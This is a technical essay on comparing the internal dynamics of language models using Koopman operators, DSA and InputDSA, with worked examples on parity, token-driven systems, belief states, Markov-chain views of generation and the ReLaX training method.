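There is a deeper difficulty with calling these trajectories dynamics. A last-layer stream has no effect on later tokens, as already noted, and the layer update shows that no layer's stream affects its successors at the same layer. A recurrent network computes h(i+1) from h(i) and the new token, but a transformer computes the stream at position i+1 after layer l from the streams that enter that layer:

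h_{i+1}(l) = h_{i+1}(l−1) + f_{l−1}(h_1(l−1), …, h_{i+1}(l−1))

The previous point on the trajectory, h_i(l), does not appear on the right.

Adding a small vector δ to h_i(l) does not change h_{i+1}(l). A fitted matrix A predicts a change of Aδ, which is wrong unless Aδ is zero.

A fit can still predict the next state well, because successive states depend on nearly the same information. Suppose an attention head gives equal weight to every token so far and each token contributes a single number, v(i). The head's output is the running average m(i) of these numbers, which obeys

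m(i+1) = (i/(i+1))·m(i) + (1/(i+1))·v(i+1)

From position 9 to position 10, this gives m(10) = 0.9m(9) + 0.1v(10). The outputs satisfy this recurrence exactly, but the head computes m(10) from the ten stored values without using m(9). Adding 1 to m(9) would therefore leave m(10) unchanged in the model, although the formula predicts an increase of 0.9.

The plain-language summary of *KoopSTD* describes larger models as having more stable internal dynamics. In a recurrent network, stability concerns what happens to a disturbance as the network runs. But in a GPT-2 model of any size, a disturbance to the last-layer stream at one token never reaches the last-layer stream at the next, so "stable" can only describe how these streams vary along the text.

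Earlier tokens influence later ones, but the influence must move up a layer each time. A change to h_i(l) can alter h_{i+1}(l+1), which can alter h_{i+2}(l+2), and so on until the layers run out. A transformer with 12 layers therefore has at most 12 of these sequential steps, whether the text has 20 tokens or 20,000. As Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) describe in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, the number of sequential steps grows with depth in a transformer and with the length of the text in a recurrent network.

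### The parity of eight bits

A small task shows how different the two computations can be even when their answers are the same. The parity of a list of bits is 1 if the list contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. At each position, the task is to give the parity of all the bits so far.

A recurrent network can store one bit, p, and flip it whenever a 1 arrives:

p(i) = p(i−1) + b(i), modulo 2

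A model that tracks the parity of eight bits one at a time makes eight updates in order. A transformer can instead combine the bits in three rounds, updating all positions in parallel. In each round, every position adds a value from its left to its own, modulo 2. That value comes from one place to the left in round 1, two places in round 2, and four places in round 3. Positions with nothing that far to their left keep their value.

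| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input bits | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After round 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After round 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After round 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Recurrent network's p | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are identical, so any method that compares only these trajectories must give a distance of 0. But the systems respond differently to a disturbance. Flipping the recurrent network's bit after position 4 changes all four later answers. Flipping the transformer's value at position 4 after round 3 changes none of them. Flipping it after round 2 changes only the answers at positions 4 and 8, because position 8 is the only later position that uses that value.

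The linear fit would also miss the recurrent network's memory. If the input bits are random, the next parity is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the current parity is. So after subtracting the mean, the best multiplier is 0 for both systems, even though the recurrent network stores its bit perfectly.

Liu and colleagues give an even shorter solution, showing that a single transformer layer can compute parity. The layer's attention half counts the ones up to each position, and its feedforward half works out whether the count is odd.

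### Shortcuts in theory and in trained models

Parity is a simple case of a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and a fixed rule for changing state when it reads a symbol:

q(t) = δ(q(t−1), σ(t))

Here q is the state, σ is the symbol and δ is the rule. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can reproduce the states of any such machine using a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with the text's length. They call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the text's length.

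The proof generalises the three rounds above. Each symbol defines a function that maps each possible state of the machine to the next state. The transformer can compose neighbouring functions without first computing the machine's current state, because composition is associative, meaning the grouping doesn't affect the result. After k rounds, each position holds the combined effect of the last 2ᵏ symbols. A text of 1,024 symbols therefore needs ten rounds, whereas a recurrent network makes 1,024 updates.

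For many automata, a fixed number of layers is enough for a text of any length, though longer texts may need wider layers. An important exception is a machine that tracks the order of five objects as they are rearranged in any possible way. Liu and colleagues show that no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width can track this order over long texts unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

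These theorems show that shortcuts exist but don't establish whether trained models use them. In experiments, Liu and colleagues found that shallow transformers learned shortcuts for a wide range of automata with ordinary training. These shortcuts were brittle and often failed on sequences of unfamiliar length. Transformers that wrote out intermediate states learned the step-by-step solution more readily, but writing them out feeds the model's output back in as input.

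Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, examined which methods language models learn. They trained or fine-tuned models to follow a set of objects through a series of rearrangements and to give the order of the objects after each one. They considered four possible algorithms:

- **Sequential:** the model applies one rearrangement per layer, from left to right.
- **Parallel:** the model combines all the rearrangements within a fixed number of layers.
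- **Associative:** the model combines neighbouring groups of rearrangements, and the groups double in size at each layer.
- **Parity-associative:** the model first finds whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders, and then works out the rest associatively.

All four algorithms give the same answers when they work, so Li and colleagues looked for differences across the layers. They trained linear classifiers to read the current order of the objects from the streams. The share of positions where the classifiers succeed should rise by an equal amount at each layer under the sequential algorithm, and double at each layer under the associative algorithm. For a sequence of eight rearrangements, the predicted share after two layers is 25 per cent for the sequential algorithm and 50 per cent for the associative one.

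They also intervened on the models by changing the first rearrangement in a sequence and then, at one layer, replacing the streams of the first few positions with those from the original run. They located where the model kept the relevant information by measuring how many positions they had to replace to restore the original answer, and how this number changed with depth.

The models consistently learned either the associative or the parity-associative algorithm. Li and colleagues found no evidence that any model updated the order step by step. Which algorithm a model learned depended heavily on chance, although an intermediate training task could steer it towards one or the other. The algorithm sometimes greatly affected accuracy on long sequences.

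Two copies of the same architecture can therefore give the same correct answers on short sequences by different methods. Their last-layer trajectories might still differ, because the streams can contain more than the answer. But comparing only the last layer leaves out the build-up across layers that Li and colleagues used to tell the algorithms apart.

### What a match can mean

If DSA finds a small distance along positions, similar linear rules can predict how activations at the chosen layers of the two models change from token to token. This may be because both models track the same thing, such as the topic of a passage or the parity of a list. The match does not show that they compute it in the same way or would respond alike to a disturbance. Testing those claims requires intervening on the streams that enter the layer, since changing a stream after the layer does not affect the streams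 at later positions in that layer.

The models may also match because they read the same text. Before the first layer, a trajectory reflects only the words and their order, so two models with similar embeddings would match there before either had computed anything. The distance between them at this point is a useful baseline. If they are no closer after layer 20 than before layer 1, the shared text may be enough to explain their similarity. To separate the text's influence from the models' own more fully, the fit must include the tokens as inputs.

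## Handling discrete tokens as inputs

A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens receives one of 50,000 possible embedding vectors at each position, so its input changes in discrete jumps. A fit that leaves out the tokens attributes their effect to the state alone, so the fitted operator describes both the model and the text.

### One system, two texts

Take a system whose state is one number and whose vocabulary has two tokens, 0 and 1:

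x(t+1) = x(t)/2 + u(t)/2

Token 0 halves the state, and token 1 moves it halfway towards 1. Both updates keep half of the old state, so the correct coefficient for the state is 0.5.

Suppose an experimenter records only x and fits the straight line that best predicts x(t+1) from x(t). Its slope is

1/2 + (1/2)·Cov(x, u)/Var(x)

If the tokens are coin flips, x(t) depends only on earlier tokens and is unrelated to u(t), so their covariance is 0 and the slope has the correct value of 0.50.

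Now let each token repeat the previous one with probability 0.9. Tokens k places apart then have a correlation of 0.8ᵏ. The state x is a weighted sum of past tokens, u(t−1)/2 + u(t−2)/4 + …, so its covariance with the next token is 0.4 + 0.4² + … = 2/3 of the token variance. The variance of x is 7/9 of the token variance. The slope is therefore 1/2 + (1/2)(6/7) = 13/14, or about 0.93. A disturbance to this system halves in one step, but a slope of 0.93 implies that halving takes more than nine steps.

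| Text | Slope from x alone | Coefficient of x when the fit includes u |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Each token repeats with probability 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Each token repeats with probability 0.1 | −0.50 | 0.50 |

The last text makes the system appear to oscillate, although it never does so by itself.

If a is the true coefficient of the state and ρ is the correlation between neighbouring tokens, the slope is (a + ρ)/(1 + aρ). Swapping a and ρ gives the same slope. A system that keeps 0.8 of its state and reads a text with a correlation of 0.5 would also give 0.93, so we can't tell from the slope how much of the persistence comes from the system.

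Adding a delay separates the two numbers. The best prediction from x(t) and x(t−1) has eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.8, one from the system and the other from the text, but the fit doesn't show which is which.

Giving both models the same text doesn't solve the problem either. On the repetitive text, a second system that keeps 0.2 of its state has a slope of 0.86. The two slopes differ by 0.07, while the true coefficients differ by 0.3.

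### How InputDSA estimates the two rules

InputDSA, by Huang and colleagues, fits a state rule A and an input rule B together:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

The simplest way to do this is DMD with control, which stacks the state and the input into one vector and finds both matrices by least squares. In the example it gives 0.5 for each. It does worse when the recording omits part of the state, as in the simulations that recorded only two of 20 variables, because the estimate of B then absorbs some of the hidden variables' own dynamics.

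InputDSA avoids this with subspace identification, a technique from control engineering:

1. Divide the recording into overlapping windows, each with a past and a future part.
2. Remove from the future observations everything that the future inputs can explain linearly. Remove the same component from the past observations and inputs.
3. Use what remains of the past to predict what remains of the future.
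4. Find the r strongest directions in this prediction. The r numbers along them summarise what the past contributes to the future, so they serve as the state.
5. Use least squares to predict each state from the previous state and input, which gives A and B.

The inputs must vary enough to reveal all their effects, a condition engineers call persistent excitation. The state must also vary along all its dimensions, and the input must not be a linear function of the state. Huang and colleagues recommend choosing the number of delays and the rank r by comparing predictions on held-out data with a forecast of no change.

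### How InputDSA compares them

The comparison uses what a pulse of input leaves behind. Immediately after the pulse, its effect on the state is B. One step later it is AB, then A²B, and so on. In the one-number example these effects are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. InputDSA places them side by side in a matrix K = (B, AB, A²B, …) and computes

min ‖CK₁ − K₂‖², over all orthogonal matrices C

Here C appears only on the left, because K turns inputs into states and both systems are assumed to receive the same inputs. This allows a direct formula to find the best C in about a millisecond, compared with about a second for DSA's search. The same C then gives separate distances for the state rules, ‖CA₁Cᵀ − A₂‖², and the input rules, ‖CB₁ − B₂‖².

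Huang and colleagues argue that a slightly extended version of the joint distance is 0 exactly when two linear systems are the same up to a rotation. Their proof also needs the inputs to be able to reach every direction of the state. Suppose the state has two numbers that don't interact, and the inputs affect only the first. At each step, the second shrinks to 0.9 of its size in one system and to 0.1 in the other. The second number doesn't affect K, so the joint distance is 0. The separate comparison of A₁ and A₂ does detect the difference.

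The most informative application concerns 15 recurrent networks trained to steer towards the source of an odour in a simulated wind. Huang and colleagues compared the five best, which found the source in 20 to 65 per cent of trials, with five that never found it. The input rules differed significantly between the groups and were similar among the successful networks. The state rules did not differ significantly, so comparing them alone would have missed the difference between the groups.

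They also analysed recordings from rats that listened to clicks on both sides and turned towards the side with more. After a rat seemed to have made up its mind, the effect of the clicks weakened and the state's own dynamics lasted longer. The inputs were counts of clicks in each 50-millisecond interval. These are whole numbers, like token numbers, but token numbers are only labels and don't measure an amount.

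### How accurate the inputs need to be

Huang and colleagues corrupted the inputs to their simulated systems in ten ways and compared the resulting distances with those from the true inputs. The correlation between the two sets of distances tended to stay above 0.75 even when the error was about as large as the input's own variation. In recurrent networks trained on a reaching task, they replaced the inputs with random numbers, and the distances between state rules still correlated strongly with the true ones.

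That last result is less reassuring than it looks, because if random inputs do nearly as well as real ones, the inputs probably had little influence on those distances.

For a system with one state variable, Huang and colleagues also derive the bias caused by noise in the recorded inputs. In the repetitive text above, noise with the same variance as the tokens would raise the state's estimated coefficient from 0.50 to 0.80 and lower the input's from 0.50 to 0.15. With coin-flip tokens, the state's coefficient would stay at 0.50 however large the noise. The bias may shift all the systems in the same direction, so the estimated distances between them can still correlate well with the true ones, but individual eigenvalues would be wrong.

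### What token embeddings would require

Huang and colleagues did not test InputDSA on transformers or text. To use it on a language model, an experimenter would first have to turn the tokens into suitable inputs.

One-hot encoding gives every token its own coordinate, which is 1 when the token occurs and 0 otherwise. Each column of B is then what one token adds to the state. The coordinates sum to 1 at every step, so delayed copies of the inputs are linearly dependent. This violates persistent excitation, but dropping one token's coordinate and adding a constant fixes it. Size is a worse problem, because a vocabulary of 50,000 with ten delays gives half a million input coordinates, and most tokens are rare.

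Embeddings are far more compact, with 768 numbers per token in GPT-2 small, but using them assumes that a token's effect on the state is linear in its embedding. Keeping only the strongest directions of the embeddings saves data, but it leaves the rest of the input unrecorded, which can bias A much as noise does.

The two models also have different embeddings, so the columns of B₁ and B₂ would refer to different inputs. InputDSA can optionally align the inputs with a second rotation, but this might pair one model's response to "yes" with the other's response to "no". Using the same set of token vectors in both fits is safer, and is possible if both models split the text in the same way.

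Training creates a further difficulty. A language model learns to predict the next token, so its stream contains information about the input that is about to arrive. The better the model predicts, the more strongly state and input correlate, and the harder it becomes to separate A from B. (When the model writes the text itself, the state also helps to choose the input.)

### Tokens that change the rule

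InputDSA assumes that a token adds the same vector to the next state whatever the current state is, which Huang and colleagues list as a limitation. Adding the tokens as inputs therefore doesn't help in the parity task from the previous section, where a linear fit missed the recurrent network's memory. If the state is 1 for an even number of ones and −1 for an odd number, token 0 leaves the state unchanged and token 1 reverses its sign. When the tokens are coin flips, the next state is uncorrelated with both the current state and the token, so B is 0 too.

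A more general rule gives each token its own matrix and its own vector:

x(t+1) = A_u x(t) + b_u

For parity, the coefficient is 1 for token 0 and −1 for token 1, and the fit is exact. But with ten state variables and 50,000 tokens, the matrices alone contain five million parameters. Grouping tokens by meaning or grammar would reduce this number, but it assumes that all tokens in a group affect the state in the same way.

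A transformer's stream at one position does not produce the next position's stream at the same layer, so A does not describe such a process even if the fit is good. The matrices AⁱB are easier to interpret. Changing a token alters later streams through attention, and AⁱB gives the predicted change i positions later. An experimenter can check this prediction by swapping one token, keeping the rest of the text the same, and measuring the difference. If two models pass this check, they can be compared by how long, and in which directions, they respond to the same tokens.

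### Delay embedding when something drives the system

Both DSA and InputDSA use delays to recover unrecorded parts of the state. Takens' theorem, as stated in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues, 2025), justifies this. It applies to a smooth, deterministic system that has settled onto a bounded set of states, called its attractor, of dimension d. For almost any single measurement of such a system, 2d + 1 successive values are enough to identify the state, so a two-dimensional attractor needs at most five.

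This version of the theorem covers only systems without external input. In 1999, Jaroslav Stark extended it to systems driven by a second deterministic system. Delayed observations can recover the states of both systems if the number of observations exceeds twice the sum of the systems' dimensions. In 2003, Stark, David Broomhead, Mike Davies and Jeremy Huke extended the theorem to arbitrary and random inputs. For a typical input sequence, 2m + 1 observations identify an m-dimensional state, but the map from observations to state depends on the sequence.

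Their results include the case in which the input selects one of finitely many maps at each step, as tokens do. In the one-number example, token 0 selects the map x/2 and token 1 selects (x + 1)/2. The jumps between tokens therefore don't by themselves prevent the results from applying to language models, but other assumptions fit these models badly.

The theorems need a state space of fixed dimension, but the key-value cache grows with every token. Keeping only the most recent tokens stops the growth but breaks another assumption, that each map is invertible. Two windows of text that differ only in their oldest token become identical when the same new token pushes it out, so the later state does not determine the earlier one.

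The dependence on the input sequence also affects ordinary DSA, which fits a single matrix to delayed activations. Each token sequence has its own map from observations to states, so that matrix has to average over all these maps. The theorems for driven systems justify using delays only when the tokens are included too.

### Whether transformers do their own delay embedding

Like an experimenter with no direct access to a system's state, transformers receive only a series of observations. They may learn to reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the series, in which case their activations would follow the dynamics of that source.

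Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete (2024), in *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models*, tested this with the Lorenz system. They compared one-layer transformers with a state-space model called a linear recurrent unit. They trained both on one of the system's three variables, with added noise, to predict the next value. The linear recurrent unit's internal state follows x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), the form that InputDSA fits.

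To see how much the models had reconstructed, the researchers trained decoders to read the two hidden variables from the activations and checked whether states close together in the Lorenz system remained close in the model. The recurrent unit did better on these measures even before training, because its initial A moves each input into a different direction and preserves it. The transformers started much worse but gradually approached the same quality. Across the models, the nonlinear decoder's accuracy correlated with prediction quality at 0.76. The recurrent units predicted slightly better and were more sensitive to noise.

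Two architectures can therefore arrive at similar reconstructions although one carries a state forward and the other recomputes it from the history.

Duthé and colleagues examined how a single attention head can perform such a reconstruction. Without a feedforward network or a skip connection, the head's prediction is a weighted sum of past observations. Softmax makes the weights positive, and the output matrix multiplies them by the same factor, so for a scalar series, the coefficients must all have the same sign.

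They demonstrated the consequence with a weight on a spring, whose next position is a fixed combination of its last two positions. For a stiff spring, both coefficients are negative, about −0.44 and −0.98, and the head reproduced the oscillation. For a softer spring, one coefficient is positive and the other negative, and the head failed. Two heads could represent the softer spring because their outputs can be combined with opposite signs.

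The full state of two connected weights consists of two positions and two speeds. A model given only one position failed with three past values but succeeded with four. In nonlinear systems, the feedforward network was also necessary. When the model received only the position of a nonlinear oscillator, attention to five past values let it distinguish moments with the same position but different directions of motion.

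A model can predict well without completely reconstructing the system. Duthé and colleagues trained a model on the speed of a fluid at one point behind a cylinder, in flows with different Reynolds numbers (a measure of how strongly inertia outweighs viscosity). The model predicted the next value well, but its internal trajectories for different flows overlapped. When the researchers supplied the Reynolds number as an input, the trajectories separated, and the error in reconstructing the whole flow from the activations fell by a factor of about 70. In text, genre or author might be a similar hidden constant. Two language models with equal prediction error could differ in whether they represent different genres or authors separately.

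### Operators built from tokens

These experiments used real-valued series. In *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026) made the inputs more like language by sorting each measurement into one of 100 bins and treating the bins as tokens. They trained small two-layer transformers on one chaotic system and tested them on continuing a series from a different system.

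The transformers seemed to use more history when the new system was more complex. Bao and colleagues found the order of the Markov chain that best approximated each model's predictions, which is the number of past tokens the chain uses. This order rose in proportion to the dimension of the attractor, although that dimension was not directly visible in the series.

They then built an operator from the model's predictions by treating each run of k tokens as a state, grouping all the contexts that ended in that run, and averaging the model's probabilities for the next token. This gave a table of the probabilities of moving from each run to the next. Such a table is called a transfer operator because it advances a probability distribution by one step. For finitely many states, it is the transpose of the Koopman matrix, so the two have the same eigenvalues. The operator's largest eigenvalues closely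 matched those that Bao and colleagues computed from the full, unseen system.

The match is stronger evidence about what the models predict than about how they predict it, because any forecaster with accurate probabilities would give a similar table. The method handles discrete tokens without treating them as continuous, and it could compare two models with the same vocabulary even if their streams differ in width. It is again limited by size, since 100 tokens give 10,000 possible pairs and 50,000 tokens give 2.5 billion.

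### Belief states

For sources that are discrete from the start, there is an exact account of the state that an ideal predictor needs. Suppose a hidden Markov model produces the text. It moves at random among a few hidden states and emits a token with each move. A reader who knows the machine but can't see its state can keep a list η of the probabilities of each hidden state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, call this list a belief state. When token x arrives, the new belief is

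η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ contains, for each pair of hidden states, the probability of emitting x while moving from the first to the second. Each token therefore has its own matrix, as in the general rule above, and the only nonlinear step is the division that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

One of their examples is a machine that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Suppose two readers start at unknown points in the sequence. The first sees 0 followed by 1, so knows that the random bit is next. The second sees 1 followed by 0 and can't tell whether the next token is the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Both give the next token even odds, but their beliefs differ. The first reader knows that the token after it will be 0, while the second gives that only a one-in-four chance.

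Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on text from a machine with three hidden states and three tokens. The ideal beliefs for this machine form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The simple system at the start of this section would also produce a fractal if its rule were x/3 + 2u/3. The two maps would send every state into the bottom or top third of the range, then into a third of that third, and so on. The states would fill a fractal called the Cantor set.

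Shai and colleagues used linear regression to look for the beliefs in the transformer's final residual stream, which had 64 numbers. They found a two-dimensional projection that closely resembled the fractal. It emerged gradually during training and still appeared when they fitted the regression to 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they assigned the beliefs to the wrong texts, the regression sent every point to the centre, so the pattern did not come from the fitting procedure alone.

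The regression shows only that the streams contain the beliefs. Like the running average in the previous section, the beliefs can follow a step-by-step rule that the model doesn't use. If two models both learn the ideal beliefs, they would match under a fit with one matrix per token even if they compute those beliefs differently, because the matrices come from the source of the text.

A second machine shows that the choice of layer matters too. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. An ideal reader of its text has 36 possible beliefs, many with the same next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues could not recover these beliefs from the final layer's stream alone, but could from the streams of all the layers joined together. In the joined streams, distances between the represented beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95)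 much more closely than they matched differences in next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The last layer can discard distinctions that don't affect the next token, so a trajectory recorded only there may lack part of the state that determines later tokens.

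## Generation steps as time, comparing models as they write

Generation is the closest thing in a standard transformer to a recurrent network's loop. The model applies the same weights at every step, and each sampled token becomes the next input.

However, the loop feeds back only the drawn token. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each drawn token carries at most 15.6 bits, while the final stream contains hundreds or thousands of numbers. A disturbance to that stream affects later steps only if it changes which token the software draws. Everything else that later steps can use is in the growing key-value cache.

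### A language model as a Markov chain

An exact description exists if the software keeps a fixed window of recent tokens and recomputes every stream from them. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, take the window as the state. At each step the model adds a token and the software drops the oldest one. The result is a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the current one. (Deleting old cache entries without recomputing the rest gives a different system, because the remaining entries still carry traces of the deleted tokens.)

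Take a model with two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of two. With probability 0.9 it repeats the token two places back, and otherwise it writes the other one. After 01, for example, it usually writes 0, which turns the window into 10. Each row of this table gives the probabilities of moving from one window to the others:

| From | to 00 | to 01 | to 10 | to 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
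| 01 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The eigenvalues of this matrix are 1, 0.894, −0.894 and 0.8. The eigenvalue 1 belongs to the stationary distribution, which gives the long-run share of time the chain spends in each window (here a quarter each). The others determine how fast the influence of the starting window fades. The negative one comes from alternating stretches such as 010101, in which the window switches between 01 and 10.

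The sampling temperature changes these eigenvalues without changing the weights. It raises each probability to the power 1/temperature, then rescales the results to sum to 1. At temperature 2, the probability 0.9 becomes 0.75, and the eigenvalues become 1, 0.707, −0.707 and 0.5. Anyone comparing two models as they write therefore also has to control the decoding settings.

Zekri and colleagues trained a small GPT-like model on a sequence of 0s and 1s with a window of three, which gives 14 states if we count the shorter prompts. The chain reached its stationary distribution after about 30 steps at temperature 2 and 300 steps at temperature 1. At temperature 0.2, it had not reached it after a million steps.

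They also prove that the stationary distribution is unique and doesn't depend on the prompt, provided that the model can get from any full window to any other. With a window of K tokens, each transition probability after n steps differs from its long-run value by at most

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1)

where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K steps, and the brackets round n/K down.

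This guarantee is too weak to be useful for real models. If the vocabulary has T tokens, there are T^K full windows. The probabilities of reaching them from a given window in K steps add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/T^K. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 1,024, which gives 50,257^1024, or about 10^4814, full windows. The bound then stays close to 1 for more than 10^4814 steps. Zekri and colleagues plot convergence for three language models with ε set to 10⁻⁶, which is far above the 1/T^K limit. The models could still converge much faster than the bound guarantees. In the two-token chain, the bound allows an error of 0.37 after 100 steps, but the actual error is below 0.00001.

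No computer could store such a matrix, although a single run of the model gives any row of it. A more basic limit for comparing models is that the exact description, like the operator that Bao and colleagues built from a model's predictions, covers what a model writes but not how the model computes it. Comparing the computation requires looking at hidden states, which are observables of the chain because the window determines them.

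### Averaging over the draws

The Koopman operator for random systems gives the expected value of an observable at the next step. For the two-token chain, it is the transition matrix acting on the list of the observable's values at the four windows, so it has the same four eigenvalues.

After averaging, an eigenvalue of 0.8 means that the model's output becomes harder to forecast from the starting window as it writes. It no longer means that some part of the activity shrinks, since the model keeps writing 0s and 1s forever.

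The definition also depends on recording a complete state. Applying the one-step operator twice gives the correct two-step forecast if the next state depends only on the current one and a fresh random draw. Suppose an experimenter records only the latest token of the two-token chain, coded as −1 or 1. In the long run, successive tokens are uncorrelated, so the best one-step multiplier is 0, and applying it twice also gives 0. But tokens two places apart have a correlation of 0.8. Recording the previous token as well recovers the eigenvalues ±0.894.

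*Koopman Operator Spectrum for Random Dynamical Systems* (Črnjarić-Žic, Maćešić and Mezić, 2019) gives a version of DMD with delays for random systems and proves that it converges to the true eigenvalues. The proof assumes ergodicity, which means that one long run visits the states in proportion to the stationary distribution. A response of 3,000 tokens can visit at most about 3,000 of GPT-2's 10^4814 windows, so the proof gives little reassurance about a fit to a single response.

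### Cycles, and claims of chaos

With greedy decoding, the two-token model always repeats the token two places back. The windows 00 and 11 stay the same, and 01 and 10 alternate forever. The transition matrix has eigenvalues 1, 1, 1 and −1, and the long-run behaviour now depends on the prompt.

Any model with greedy decoding and a sliding window must end in a cycle like these. It has finitely many possible windows, so some window must eventually occur twice. The same window always leads to the same next token, so everything after the second occurrence repeats what followed the first. (A model that stops writing has reached the simplest kind of cycle, a resting point.) But the argument only guarantees a repeat within about 10^4814 steps for GPT-2, so a text of ordinary length may end before any cycle appears.

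Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, argue that generation shows signs of chaos, which would mean that it never repeats exactly and tiny differences grow exponentially. They add small random vectors of a fixed size to the embeddings of a prompt, generate text from each version and follow the newest token's hidden state. Nearby trajectories stay within bounds but move apart in sudden jumps. They also compute Jacobians for the parts of a layer and find that attention and the feedforward network amplify disturbances, while normalisation and the skip connection counteract this.

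The cycle argument alone doesn't refute the claims of chaos. A computer simulation of the Lorenz system also has finitely many states and must eventually repeat, yet it is still a useful model of chaos. The jumps are a better reason for doubt. If the two best tokens have nearly equal scores, a small disturbance can reverse their order, and the model then continues a different text. A disturbance too small to change any choice leaves the text the same. It can still reach later streams through attention to the prompt, but it can't grow by being fed back through the generated tokens, because they carry no trace of it. In ordinary chaos, making the disturbance smaller only delays the divergence. Repeating the experiment with ever smaller disturbances would show whether the trajectories still separate.

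Jaca and colleagues also report fractal structure in the hidden states, especially in the last layers. This is weak evidence for chaos in a system that receives tokens, because the rule x/3 + 2u/3 from the previous section also produces a fractal, even though each token brings any two states closer together.

### Measuring how varied the dynamics are

ReLaX is a training method that uses Koopman eigenvalues to keep a model's dynamics varied. It builds on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model writes answers to problems and a program checks them. In a common form, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model generates several answers to each problem, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Such training tends to make a model's output less varied, which can keep it from moving beyond the first solution it found.

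Zhang, Chen and colleagues suggest in *ReLaX* that the loss of variety in the text is a symptom of rigid internal dynamics. They model the last-layer state at step t as

x(t) = F(x(t−1), ω(t))

where ω(t) is the randomness of sampling. They measure the variety of these dynamics as follows:

1. Record the last-layer stream at every token of an answer.
2. Convert each stream into 50 observables by multiplying it by a matrix W and squeezing each result into the range from 0 to 1. The researchers train W once, on answers from the first training step, so that the modes of the fitted operator have small residuals. They then keep W fixed.
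3. Fit an operator to the observables of each answer by least squares.
4. Compute the variance of the sizes of its eigenvalues. This is the dynamic spectral dispersion (DSD).

For example, four eigenvalues of size 0.9 give a DSD of 0, and sizes of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 give a DSD of 0.1. The measure ignores the eigenvalues' angles, so the spiral A₁ and the straight contraction A₃ from the first section both score 0.

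The fixed W makes it possible to compare one model at different stages of training. In Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, which handle images as well as text, both DSD and output variety fell quickly within the first 50 steps of ordinary GRPO. ReLaX counters this by rewarding high DSD, but only in answers that score above their group's average. It also penalises answers with a DSD above 10 for departing too far from the original model.

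Models trained this way did better on mathematics. These are average scores over six tests:

| Base model | Ordinary GRPO | ReLaX |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.4 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.6 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.9 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.2-3B-Instruct | 27.1 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1 | 52.4 |

The published averages for the three Qwen2.5 models are lower because they divide the sum of six scores by seven. The gains were uneven, and for Qwen2.5-7B more than three-quarters of the improvement came from two tests, the AMC contests of 2022 and 2023. The GRPO baseline for both 7B models is SimpleRL, another team's model, so differences in training data may account for part of the gap. On seven tests that combine images and text, ReLaX raised the 7B base model's average score from 47.9 to 53.2, slightly above the previous best of 52.5 for a model of that size.

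### Whether the gains confirm the dynamical reading

The gains show that the extra training term is useful, but not that it works by making the dynamics richer. In *ReLaX*'s comparisons, DSD and performance often did not rise and fall together. Directly rewarding varied output raised DSD in the 3B image model but made its performance worse. Another method, KL-Cov, improved performance modestly even though DSD still fell. DSD also did not strongly predict whether an individual answer was correct.

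How ReLaX applies the reward seems to matter more than high DSD itself. Rewarding DSD in all answers, including poor ones, made training collapse and left the model worse than before. Making the DSD reward ten times larger than usual also harmed performance. A useful control would reward good answers for a static kind of variety, such as the spread of their hidden states regardless of order. If that worked equally well, the eigenvalues would be unnecessary.

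The threshold of 10 raises a further doubt about what DSD measures. If every eigenvalue has a size of at most 1, the variance of their sizes can't exceed 0.25. A variance above 10 requires at least one eigenvalue larger than 6.3, which means a component that grows more than sixfold at every token. Observables confined between 0 and 1 can't sustain that growth, so unless the software rescales DSD, values near the threshold come from unstable fits. When the researchers removed the threshold, DSD grew without limit and training collapsed after about 50 steps.

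The equation for the dynamics is also incomplete, because x(t) depends only on the previous last-layer state and the random draw. The slides for *ReLaX* call the model a "Stochastic Autonomous System", but also note that its state at each step depends on all the earlier steps. That dependence runs through the cache, which the equation omits. As with last-layer streams during reading, F can fit well and still be only a statistical summary of the text and the model together.

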